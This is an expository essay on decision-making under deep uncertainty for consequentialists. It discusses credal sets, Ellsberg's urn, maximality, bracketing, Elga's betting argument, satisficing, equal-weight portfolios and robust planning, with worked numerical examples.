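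This matters when the donor decides what to investigate. Suppose she puts *q* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.4, which makes her donation worth 12 QALYs. A month of reading about population would be equally likely to raise *r* to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. The donation would then be worth 108 or −84 QALYs, and in the second case she would keep her money, for a value of 0. Reading first therefore gives her an average of 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 0 = 54 QALYs, which is 42 more than donating now. She could instead spend the month studying bednets and learn whether the direct benefit is 50 or 70 QALYs. The donation would then be worth 2 or 22 QALYs, and she would make it either way, so the month would be wasted. Lewis thinks the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, has probably made this mistake by studying the measurable effects of charities and guessing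 at the rest.

He partly follows his own recommendation. He believes that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good overall than giving to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to sick children. But he says this belief depends much less on bednet trials than on poorly informed guesses, such as the guess that economic growth in poor countries tends to improve the long-term future.

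Lewis offers his record as a forecaster as evidence that such guesses are better than nothing. In December 2017 he gave a 10% probability that another country would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the euro before 2019. He knew hardly anything about politics in most of the 27 countries, and no referendum followed. Across all his forecasts, many on subjects he knew very little about, he averaged about 0.23 on Brier's original scale. The median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.5. Lewis infers that quick guesses about the distant future are probably better than chance too, and a donor with nothing else to go on needs only a slight advantage over chance.

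Trammell (2019) is less optimistic in *Simplifying cluelessness*. In a passage Lewis quotes, he predicts that on some questions people's guesses will be no better than random until they have thought for long enough, which could mean a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis thinks the forecasting evidence points to the shorter end. That evidence comes from questions that resolve within a year or so, and Lewis admits that he based his 10% mostly on how rarely such referendums happen. There are no such frequencies for the effects of population growth on the next thousand years. A shared bias could even make people's guesses worse than a coin toss, and nobody would see the outcome in time to detect it.

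The same doubt affects the figure of 42 QALYs, which assumes that if the donor's credence moves to 0.6 after a month of reading, 0.6 is a better estimate than 0.4 was. But her credence can also move because she happened to read a persuasive book, in which case the month has gained her nothing. Lewis himself expects that even a decade of thought about economic growth would reduce his uncertainty only a little, though it would change his estimate. If such questions proved hopeless, he would be roughly indifferent to them, as he is to hurricanes. Greaves explores the possibility that a donor in this position should not have a single probability for *r*.

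## Choosing with a set of probabilities instead of one

The donor might say that the probability that a larger population would be better is "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7". An orthodox Bayesian would press her for a single number. Other philosophers and economists would accept her answer and represent her belief with a *credal set*, a set containing every probability function that her evidence doesn't rule out. Each act then has a range of expected utilities, so she can no longer just choose the act with the highest expected utility.

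### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the urn to discuss two choices between bets that each pay $100:

| Choice | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
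| Second | Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, so they take the known chance both times. No single probability function supports both preferences. Someone who prefers red to black must think black less than 1/3 likely. She must then think yellow more than 1/3 likely, because black and yellow add up to 2/3. So she must think "red or yellow" more than 2/3 likely, and should bet on it in the second choice. Her preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both.

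These people may be making a mistake, as people often do with gambles. A better argument for credal sets starts from what evidence can support. Elga (2010) gives a good example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects credal sets. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? It seems wrong to answer 18%, 54% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't help. There is also hardly any evidence about whether an even number of people were born in 1984, but 50% is clearly about right. So a shortage of evidence justifies a range only if it also leaves unclear which number is right.

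If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, a consequentialist who defines right acts by evidential probability can't require a more exact estimate. An agent who settled on 54% for the toothpaste would be claiming to know more than her evidence supports.

A credal set also contains more information than a list of ranges. Black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every function in the set. An agent who wrote down only the separate ranges could not work out that "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3.

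### Three rules and one choice

Suppose act A yields 100 with probability *p* and −60 otherwise, while act B yields 10 for certain. A's expected utility is 160*p* − 60, so the acts are equally good when *p* is 0.4375. The agent can conclude from her evidence only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6, so A's expected utility is between −12 and 36.

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest | −12 for A, 10 for B | B |
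| Midpoint: use the middle of the range, *p* = 0.45 | 12 for A, 10 for B | A |
| Maximality: reject an act only if some other act is better on every function in the set | A is better on some functions, B on others | either |

The worst-case rule explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red is worth at least $33 and a bet on black might be worth nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" might be worth only $33. But the rule is very pessimistic. The agent would still choose B if *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.99, even though A's expected utility could then be as high as 98.4.

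Mogensen notes that the worst-case rule can also require an agent to pay to avoid free information. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and A would succeed, or if it lands tails and A would fail. Whatever *p* is, the ticket has a 50% chance of paying, so she prefers it to a certain 45. If she sees the coin land heads, her chance of winning becomes *p*, which could be as low as 0.3. If she sees tails, it becomes 1 − *p*, which could be as low as 0.4. In either case she would then prefer the 45, so she would pay up to 5 not to see the coin before choosing.

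Elga's objection to the midpoint rule is that evidence too vague to fix a probability shouldn't fix an exact price. If an agent's range for toothpaste is 10% to 80%, the rule requires her to value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45. The midpoints may also be incoherent. If an urn contains red, black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, each colour has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5. An agent who separately priced a $100 ticket on each colour would pay $150 for three tickets that together pay exactly $100.

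Maximality avoids both problems by leaving the choice open, but it can permit acts that are not best under any function in the set. Suppose a third act, C, yields 30 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, for an expected utility between 2 and 14. B is better than C when *p* is below 0.5, and A is better than C when *p* is above about 0.42, so C is never the best act. But C is better than A when *p* is 0.3 and better than B when *p* is 0.6. Maximality therefore permits C, because neither A nor B is better than C under every function.

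An agent could exclude C by requiring an act to be best according to at least one probability function in the set. Mogensen objects to this stricter rule because no single function supports both of the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn. He thinks every rule has faults and concludes only that nobody can rule out maximality.

These rules also change which acts are right or wrong under consequentialism. Under maximality, A and B are both right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, on which it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do, so there may be no settled fact about whether choosing A is right.

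### When nearly everything is permitted

Mogensen argues that maximality, though it seems reasonable for a choice between A and B, permits far more options once an agent takes remote effects into account. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity spent about $4,500 to save a young child's life, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average wish. The malaria charity therefore looks like the easy choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

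But the remote effects could easily outweigh a child's life. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, reducing the risk by one in 10 quadrillion is worth as much as saving one life. Saving children from malaria could affect the risk of extinction through population, economic growth, technology or the environment, and the evidence about each is weak or mixed. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable credal set includes at least one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good. If so, maximality permits the donor to give to either charity.

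He isn't recommending Make-A-Wish, and he admits he can't prove the credal set has to be so wide. He relies on the intuition that nobody's evidence could rule out such small effects, and he expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities.

The donor's earlier calculation shows why more research might not help her. She thought it 70% likely that saving a child would increase the population. If the knock-on effect is worth 6,000 QALYs for better or worse, her donation is worth 60 + 2,400 × (2*r* − 1), where *r* is the probability that a larger population is better. Suppose years of research narrowed *r* to between 0.45 and 0.55. The donation's value would still range from −180 to 300 QALYs, and maximality would still permit her to give or to keep her money. The worst-case rule would settle her choice, but on the basis of the remote effects rather than the benefit to the child.

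The same reasoning could permit much worse acts than a gift to Make-A-Wish. With a single probability function, a consequentialist can condemn Hitler for the results he could expect. At Bostrom's rate, however, a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction is worth as much as ten million lives. To condemn an atrocity that kills ten million people under maximality, her evidence must therefore exclude every function on which the atrocity lowers that risk by more than one in a billion. She may have such evidence, but anyone who accepts Mogensen's result for charities has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to atrocities.

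### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues agree with Mogensen about the credal set but want to keep the ordinary judgement that the malaria charity is the better choice. They propose *bracketing*, setting aside the consequences the agent is clueless about and choosing based on the rest.

Their example has three beneficiaries: a child who might get malaria, a child who wants a wish granted, and the future. Saving the first child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the probability that resources will run out is 0.3, so the total expected value is 6. If she gives to the malaria charity, suppose the probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the total is between −60 and 30. She can't tell which gift is better for the future, so she leaves the future out and compares only the benefits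 to the children, which favor the malaria charity by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3, but then Make-A-Wish is at least as good for the future on every probability function, and she has no reason to leave the future out.)

The simplest version of bracketing considers one beneficiary at a time, and it can recommend an act that is certain to do less good than an alternative. Suppose one grant gives 1 unit of good to Maya and 10 to either Omar or Lena, depending on an event about which the donor knows nothing. A second grant gives Maya nothing but gives 20 to whichever of Omar and Lena the first grant would leave out. Whatever happens, the first grant does 11 units of good and the second does 20. But the donor can't tell which grant is better for Omar or which is better for Lena. Under this version of bracketing, she therefore ignores Omar and Lena and chooses the first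 grant because it is better for Maya.

Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so she chooses the second grant. But both versions can lead to preferences that go round in a circle, as with these three grants:

| Grant | Maya | Omar, if the event happens | Omar, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
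| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, because in each comparison she can't tell which is better for Omar, so she considers only Maya. But she prefers Z to X, because whatever happens, Omar gains more from that switch than Maya loses. If she starts with X, someone could charge her a small fee for each of three swaps, from X to Z, from Z to Y and from Y back to X.

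To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have her compare whole plans before she brackets anything. She discards any plan that is worse than another workable plan on every function, which rules out paying three fees to end up where she started. But they suspect their rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information about the consequences she has set aside. That would be a serious fault if, as Lewis argues, donors most need to investigate the effects they know least about.

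The recommendation also depends on how the donor groups the consequences. Because acts change who will exist, Kollin and colleagues suggest that she could group them by region of space and time instead of by person. Suppose she puts the future and the child at risk of malaria in one region, and the child who wants a wish in another. She can't tell which gift is better for the first region, so she sets it aside, and Make-A-Wish wins by 1 to 0. Smaller regions would avoid this result, but she needs a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on which charity she wants to win.

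Bracketing also doesn't show that the malaria charity has better results overall. Defenders of bracketing can treat it as a rule about what to choose, not about which results are better. A consequentialist would then sometimes have to choose an act without being able to say that it was better in expectation.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would have a single probability for each claim. He imagines offering someone two bets about a claim H, one straight after the other. The bet against H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it's false. The bet on H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it's false. She knows in advance that she will get both offers, cares only about money and won't change her mind about H in between. If she accepts both, she is certain to gain $5.

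If her credence in H is *p*, the bet against H is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and the bet on H is worth 25*p* − 10. She should therefore accept the bet against H if *p* is below 0.6, and the bet on H if *p* is above 0.4. Every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so anyone with a single credence will accept at least one bet. But if her credences range from 0.1 to 0.8, the bet against H is worth between −5 and 12.5 dollars, and the bet on H between −7.5 and 10. Maximality then permits her to refuse both bets, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5.

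A government could make the same mistake. One department might turn down flood banks that gain 15 in a wet season and lose 10 in a dry one, while another turns down a reservoir that gains 15 in a dry season and loses 10 in a wet one. Each decision looks defensible on its own, but the two projects together would have gained 5 whether the season was wet or dry.

An obvious repair is to require her to accept the bet on H once she has refused the bet against it. Elga considers several justifications for this. One is that refusing the first bet narrows her range of probabilities for H, but by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make someone unsure about rain confident of it. Others are that she must follow a plan she has made, or that refusing both bets would be an irrational sequence of choices. Elga replies by comparing her with a woman who is offered only the bet on H. Both have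 the same beliefs and face the same possible gains and losses, so he thinks rationality can't require one to accept the bet and leave the other free to refuse it.

Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

Others deny that credal sets lead to refusing both bets. Mogensen reports a reply by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, in which the agent uses the worst-case rule and thinks ahead. If she has accepted the bet against H, adding the bet on H turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5, so she will accept it too. If she has refused the bet against H, she will also refuse the bet on H and gain nothing. She can foresee all this, so she accepts both. This answers Elga's example, but relies on a very pessimistic rule.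 Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not made his case.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness. Suppose the agent's credence in H is vague in the way the boundary between red and orange is. On every way of making it precise, at least one of her refusals is a mistake. Refusing both was then definitely wrong, even though it is indefinite which refusal was the mistake. This also fits the view that it can be indeterminate what an agent ought to do.

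Even if Elga is right, his argument gives the donor a reason to use the same number in all her decisions but doesn't help her choose it. He points out that his conclusion allows several probability functions to be rational on the same evidence, as long as each agent has only one. The donor could satisfy him by setting *r* at 0.45 and keeping her money, or at 0.55 and giving it away.

### Finding the ends of the range

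A range may be no easier to estimate than a single probability, because it has two ends, and evidence too vague to support a probability of 0.45 seems unlikely to support ends of exactly 0.3 and 0.6. Some philosophers reply that the ends are vague too. Mogensen mentions that probability functions could belong to the set to different degrees, but an agent would then have to estimate those degrees.

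There is no accepted method for deciding how wide the range should be. Roger White discusses a proposal to include every objective chance the evidence leaves open. Mogensen repeats a counterexample from James Joyce, in which you draw a coin at random from an urn. For every coin in the urn biased towards one side, there is another equally biased towards the other. Your coin could have almost any bias, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly 0.5.

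Even a cautious agent has to exclude some extreme probability functions before she has evidence against them, because if she makes her range as wide as possible, she can never learn anything. In the earlier example, each report that a cube was small tripled the odds. Six reports would narrow a range of 1/8 to 1/2 to between 99.0% and 99.9%, but they would not narrow a range of 0 to 1 at all. A function that started at one in a million would rise only to about 0.07%, and the set would contain others that started far lower.

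Often she doesn't need to know exactly where the range ends, and in those cases a range is easier to find than a single number. If she is sure that *p* is above 0.5, she should choose A under any of the three rules, however high *p* might go. If she is sure that the range extends well above and well below 0.4375, maximality permits either act.

But when the range includes 0.4375, maximality doesn't settle her choice, and the rules that do settle it depend on the endpoints of the range. Under the midpoint rule, lowering the top of the range from 0.6 to 0.57 moves the midpoint to 0.435 and changes her choice from A to B. Under the worst-case rule, she would choose A if the range began at 0.44 and B if it began at 0.43. Planners can avoid stating endpoints by testing a policy against many scenarios, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

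## Decision procedures that need fewer estimates

An agent who can't narrow her range of probabilities may do better to use a method that doesn't require probabilities. Consequentialists have long recommended such methods for most everyday decisions, while still judging decisions by how good their results are.

### Two levels of moral thinking

John Stuart Mill's critics complained that nobody has time to calculate an act's effects on general happiness before doing it. He replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole history of the species to learn which kinds of act do good. They already know that theft is harmful and needn't work it out again each time they are tempted to steal. Mill compared them to sailors, who take an almanac to sea with the astronomical calculations already done. He thought people had to return to the principle of utility only when secondary rules,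 such as the rule against theft, conflicted.

R. M. Hare developed a two-level account of moral reasoning in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive* level, a person follows fairly simple principles she learned growing up. At the *critical* level, she compares consequences in detail to choose those principles and resolve conflicts between them. Hare imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge, instant thought and no selfishness, who would need only the critical level. People also need the intuitive level because they lack time and information, and because someone who calculates under temptation tends to reach the answer that suits her.

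Calculating can also spoil the result the agent wants. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984) describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a professional's advice he learns to enjoy the game for its own sake, and he plays better. He still wants to win, since he would have dropped the new attitude if it hadn't worked, but on court he no longer thinks about winning. Railton's character Juan looks after his wife because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Juan isn't what Railton calls a *subjective consequentialist*, someone who thinks an agent facing any choice should try to work out which act would do the most good.

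Juan can ignore nearly all the probabilities in Feldman's procedure. But he still relies on a rough judgement that the world is better when people can have close relationships than when everyone keeps asking who needs help most.

### Whether an unusable standard gives guidance

If nobody can apply the standard of expected utility when choosing, it may seem to give no guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it natural to think that morality should give agents usable guidance when a choice matters. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* denies that an adequate theory has to do this, because what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can keep track of it. This reply may save the theory from refutation, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do.

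A better reply is that people can use a standard to choose a method. Bales's investor can't use his rule about shares to pick shares, but after five years she can use it to compare two brokers and adopt the better one's method. So a standard can be useful even if nobody can apply it when choosing, as long as somebody can apply it later. For example, a hospital can find out within ten years whether a rule about prescribing has saved lives. But nobody can check the rule's effects over ten thousand years, so the objection still has force for effects that distant.

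Railton considers a stranger case where a person who wants to be as happy as possible would be happiest if he stopped believing that only happiness mattered. Railton thinks this wouldn't refute the standard, since the person would give up the belief in order to meet it. But he could no longer use the standard to notice that his new way of life had stopped making him happy. Juan avoids this problem because he is still willing to question his life.

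### Fixed rules

Someone who follows the rule "never lie" doesn't have to estimate how likely each result of a lie is. But whoever chose the rule had to judge the results of following it, and the person following it has to recognise when it applies. Recognising this is easy for a rule against lying but harder for a rule against causing harm. A doctor can't be certain of obeying "never kill a patient", for example, because almost any drug has some chance of killing someone.

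The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that banning every act with any chance of breaking a rule would be far too restrictive. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains that a common solution is to forbid an act only if its probability of breaking the rule exceeds some limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, Jill has to estimate only the probability of death, but she may have to estimate it very precisely. If she also raises the limit for more beneficial drugs, she is close to maximizing expected utility again.

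Rules of thumb also depend on experience, which people lack in new situations. De Luca-Baratta, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk*, gives the example of programming a self-driving car for an unavoidable crash. The car could save as many people as possible or always protect its passengers. Buyers may avoid a car that would sacrifice them, and more people may then die because fewer drivers switch to self-driving cars, which are safer. Suppose that protecting passengers costs 50 extra lives a year in such crashes, while each additional 1% of drivers who switch saves 30. Protecting passengers then saves more lives if it persuades more than another 1.7% of drivers to switch, and the manufacturer has no traditional rule for predicting whether it will.

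De Luca-Baratta recommends minimizing the risk of grave harm in such cases. This works for a man on a roof in thick fog deciding whether to throw a brick, since he can eliminate the risk by not throwing it. But people may die with either car design, so the manufacturer still has to compare the risks.

### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described people who decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that qualifies. He called this *satisficing*. A satisficer needs no estimates for the options she never reaches, but she still has to judge the ones she inspects, including their risks. To set her standard, she also needs some idea of what is available.

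That idea can be rough. Suppose a college is looking for a tutoring programme. The programmes' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and inspecting each one costs 2.

| Lowest acceptable value | Average number inspected | Average value of the programme chosen | Average value minus cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
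| 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 |

The best standard is 80, but any standard from 60 to 90 leaves the college at most 5 worse off. A bigger mistake would be serious, because if no programme were worth more than 70, a college that insisted on 80 would search for ever. This is why Simon expected people to lower their standards after a long search.

Michael Slote uses "satisficing" for a different idea from Simon's. He thinks a person may sell her house for a good price even if she could get a better one with no extra effort. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) points out that Slote's claim is about which choices are right when all the options are in view, whereas Simon's satisficing is a way to search for options. Slote's version doesn't reduce the number of estimates needed, because the seller may know exactly what she is giving up. A consequentialist who thinks the right act is always the one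 with the highest expected utility can use Simon's method but has to reject Slote's claim.

### Simple heuristics and equal division

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied decision rules that ignore some of the available information. In *tallying*, a person counts the considerations that favor each option and picks the option with the higher count. She needs no probabilities or weights, but she has to know which considerations matter. In *take-the-best*, she uses only the most reliable consideration that distinguishes the options, so she also has to rank the considerations by reliability. Such rules can be quicker than complicated ones and also more accurate, because a rule with many estimated quantities can fit chance patterns in the data.

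In investment, the standard optimizing model needs estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of returns moves together. For 25 assets, that is 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates, and for 50 assets it is 1,325. An investor who divides her money equally among the assets needs none of these estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models, including some designed to reduce estimation error. They tested each model on seven datasets, using returns that had not gone into its estimates. No model was consistently better than equal division in return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required, because errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain from optimizing. Using figures typical of American shares,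 they calculated that the standard model and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gigerenzer has popularised the 500-year figure, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research is messier than Gigerenzer's account of it.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. In their main test, they made the estimates for each optimizing model from the previous 120 months, held the resulting investments for a month and then started again, with trading costs of 0.5%. Here are the results for the standard model in three sets of assets, given as *Sharpe ratios* (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns).

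| Assets | Equal division | Optimizing with estimates | Optimizing with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the American share market | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| American industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Portfolios based on company size, value and momentum | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The last column shows roughly how well an investor could have done with correct estimates. With real estimates, the model did much worse than equal division on the industry data and much better on the last dataset. Gelmini and Uberti found more cases than the original study did in which some strategy beat equal division, but no strategy beat it on every dataset and every measure.

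Equal division still depends on what the investor puts on her list. If she lists ten American funds and one Japanese fund, she will put 91% of her money in America. The result also doesn't transfer easily to charity. Investors spread their money partly to reduce risk, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average doesn't have that reason to spread donations. If one charity does 100 times as much good per pound as each of nine others, dividing a gift equally among the ten loses 89% of the good it could have done.

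### Reasoning from past cases

In 1995 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published *case-based decision theory*, in which an agent judges an act by how well it worked in similar situations. Let *p* be her present problem. For each past problem *q* in which she knows that someone chose act *a*, let *r* be the result and s(*p*, *q*) the similarity between the two problems. The value of the act is then

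V(*a*) = s(*p*, q₁) × u(r₁) + s(*p*, q₂) × u(r₂) + …

The decision-maker doesn't need to list possible states or give them probabilities. She gives an act nobody has tried a value of 0, and she sets the utility of a barely acceptable result at 0 too. She therefore keeps choosing an act that has worked well enough and tries something new only after disappointing results, much as a satisficer would.

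She has to judge similarity instead of probability. Another version of the theory divides the sum by the total similarity, which gives a weighted average. Suppose the engineer applies this version to her records of 3,000 dams, whose reservoirs were all filled at normal speed. She gives a weight of 1 to each of the six dams most like hers, none of which failed. She gives 0.5 to each of the other 54 dams on fissured rock, three of which failed. Seven of the remaining 2,940 dams failed.

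- If each of these has a weight of 0.01, the weighted failure rate is (3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.01) / (6 + 27 + 29.4) = 2.5%.
- If each has a weight of 0.1, the rate is (3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.1) / (6 + 27 + 294) = 0.67%.

She should fill the reservoir slowly if the risk is above 1%, so her choice depends on how similar she thinks ordinary dams are to hers, which is the problem of choosing a reference class again. If she gave every dam a weight of either 1 or 0, the weighted average would be the failure rate in the class of dams she weighted 1. The theory is more useful when she remembers what happened in similar cases but can't list everything that might happen next.

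### Planning for many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision-making* for policies with very uncertain long-term effects. Planners simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. A search program selected 1,611 combinations of values for the uncertain quantities to represent their full range. The researchers measured how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future. They found that adding the subsidy could improve on a tax alone if people's preferences varied and the technology became either more efficient at scale or better known as people adopted it.

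Planners can use early results to improve their options as well as to choose between them. In the flood-protection example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, they may think of a new arrangement of walls or revise the list of futures, then run the analysis again.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose *robust satisficing*, in which planners decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Planners no longer need a probability for each future, but they still need a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and a way to measure how wide each set is. Suppose a water board measures this by counting simulated futures, and it simulates 60 wet ones and 40 dry ones. Flood banks are good enough in all the wet futures and a reservoir in all the dry ones, so the board chooses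 the flood banks. If its programmers had happened to generate 40 wet futures and 60 dry ones, it would have chosen the reservoir.

Counting futures like this gives the same answer as treating them all as equally probable and assigning satisfactory outcomes a utility of 1 and all others 0. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is hard to deny that such a method uses probabilities. Planners could instead count the probability functions in a credal set on which a policy has satisfactory expected results. This might avoid the objection if no function in the set is the correct one. But planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests they think there is a correct function.

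Mogensen and Thorstad also give a reason for counting satisfactory results instead of best ones. In their analogy, each probability function is a voter. If 60% favour a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, adding a second mixed policy with a larger subsidy may split the 60% evenly, so the tax alone wins with 40% of the votes. If each voter can approve every satisfactory policy, the vote no longer splits, because most that approve one mixed policy will also approve the other.

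### Looking back from each outcome

In Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, the agent imagines each way an act could turn out and asks whether she could then defend having chosen it. His example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she loses the toss, she can say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple, but she has no such defence for passing up that chance if she takes the apple.

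Kolker and colleagues programmed this method for an imaginary university library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed. But the recommendation would use their data, and they might find out. The researchers supplied the probabilities: a 60% chance that the student uses the book if the system recommends it, a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it, and a 5% chance that the others find out.

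In the program's utilitarian version, a better outcome gives grounds for regretting a worse one if the act that led to the better outcome had at least as high an expected utility. The student's chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% with the recommendation and 30% without it. If passing is worth 1, discovery costs 5 and the chance of discovery is 5%, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29. Ignoring the book has an expected utility of 0.30, so the program ignores it. The program would have recommended the book if the chance of discovery were below 4.8%. It also accepts probabilities in words, but "almost certainly not" covers 2% to 12%.

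When all the utilities are on one scale, the program therefore chooses the act with the highest expected utility (ties aside), and it needs all the probabilities that an ordinary calculation does. Its advantages are that it can explain its choices and combine different moral theories. In another test, the researchers gave value only to passing but added a rule against misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book then broke the rule, while ignoring the book remained defensible in the 30% of cases where the student passed anyway. The program therefore ignored the book.

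Users can also rank one outcome as immeasurably worse than another, so they don't have to decide exactly how much worse it is. If they rank discovery as immeasurably worse than failing the test, the program will ignore the book even if the chance of discovery is one in a billion. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-ranked consideration takes priority however improbable it is.

### The regress objection

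Suppose a hospital adopts a prescribing rule because it expects the rule to do more good than calculating case by case. That expectation is an estimate of results. If the hospital needs a method for making the estimate, it also has to choose that method by its expected results, and so on without end.

The hospital can stop the regress by trying both procedures and comparing the results, without estimating how likely each outcome is for each patient. Suppose results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 units, and the rule does 5 units better on average. If the hospital randomly assigns 128 patients to each procedure, the expected difference between the two averages is twice its standard error, which is usually enough to notice. If the rule does only 1 unit better, the hospital needs 3,200 patients for each procedure to reach the same ratio. The hospital has to assume that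 future patients will resemble past ones, but anyone who calculates expected utilities from past frequencies makes the same assumption.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) uses statistical theory in a similar way to answer Lenman. People may not know whether a particular act will turn out well, but they can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. For example, the earlier act with foreseeable effects worth +5 had only a 52% chance of being better than doing nothing, because its distant effects had a standard deviation of 100. If people perform 1,600 such acts and the distant effects are independent, the foreseeable effects add up to 8,000, while the standard deviation of the total distant effects is only 4,000. Together, the acts then have about a 98% chance of doing more good than harm.

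Burch-Brown accepts that this reasoning applies only to events that people can usefully model with a probability distribution, and that it is hard to specify when small influences will cancel out. My figures also assume that the distant effects average zero. If each act instead does 10 units of distant harm on average, the 1,600 acts do 16,000 units of harm against 8,000 of foreseeable good. The hospital's records would look equally good in both cases, because they don't include the distant effects.

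Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same difficulty for robust planning. RAND developed the method only around 2000, so nobody has observed its effects over centuries. The available studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. The evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty doesn't show that robust planning does better than other alternatives. If planners knew which methods worked over such long periods, they wouldn't be so uncertain. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. A consequentialist therefore can't yet defend a method for planning the next thousand years by its record, as they could a hospital's prescribing rule.

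### Different procedures for people and machines

Machines should probably satisfice less than people, because they can inspect options with less effort. If a computer reduced the loss from inspecting each tutoring programme from 2 units to 0.02, the college's best standard would rise from 80 to 98. The college would inspect 50 programmes on average and end up with 98 units after subtracting those losses. Computers also allow robust planning to consider many more futures. Mogensen and Thorstad contrast the two or three that one guide to traditional scenario planning recommends with the 1,611 that Robalino and Lempert consider.

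The optimizing models lacked data, not computing power, so faster calculation does not remove the case for equal division. A machine with ten years of returns for 50 assets must estimate the same 1,325 numbers as a person, and it too may do better to ignore them and divide the money equally.

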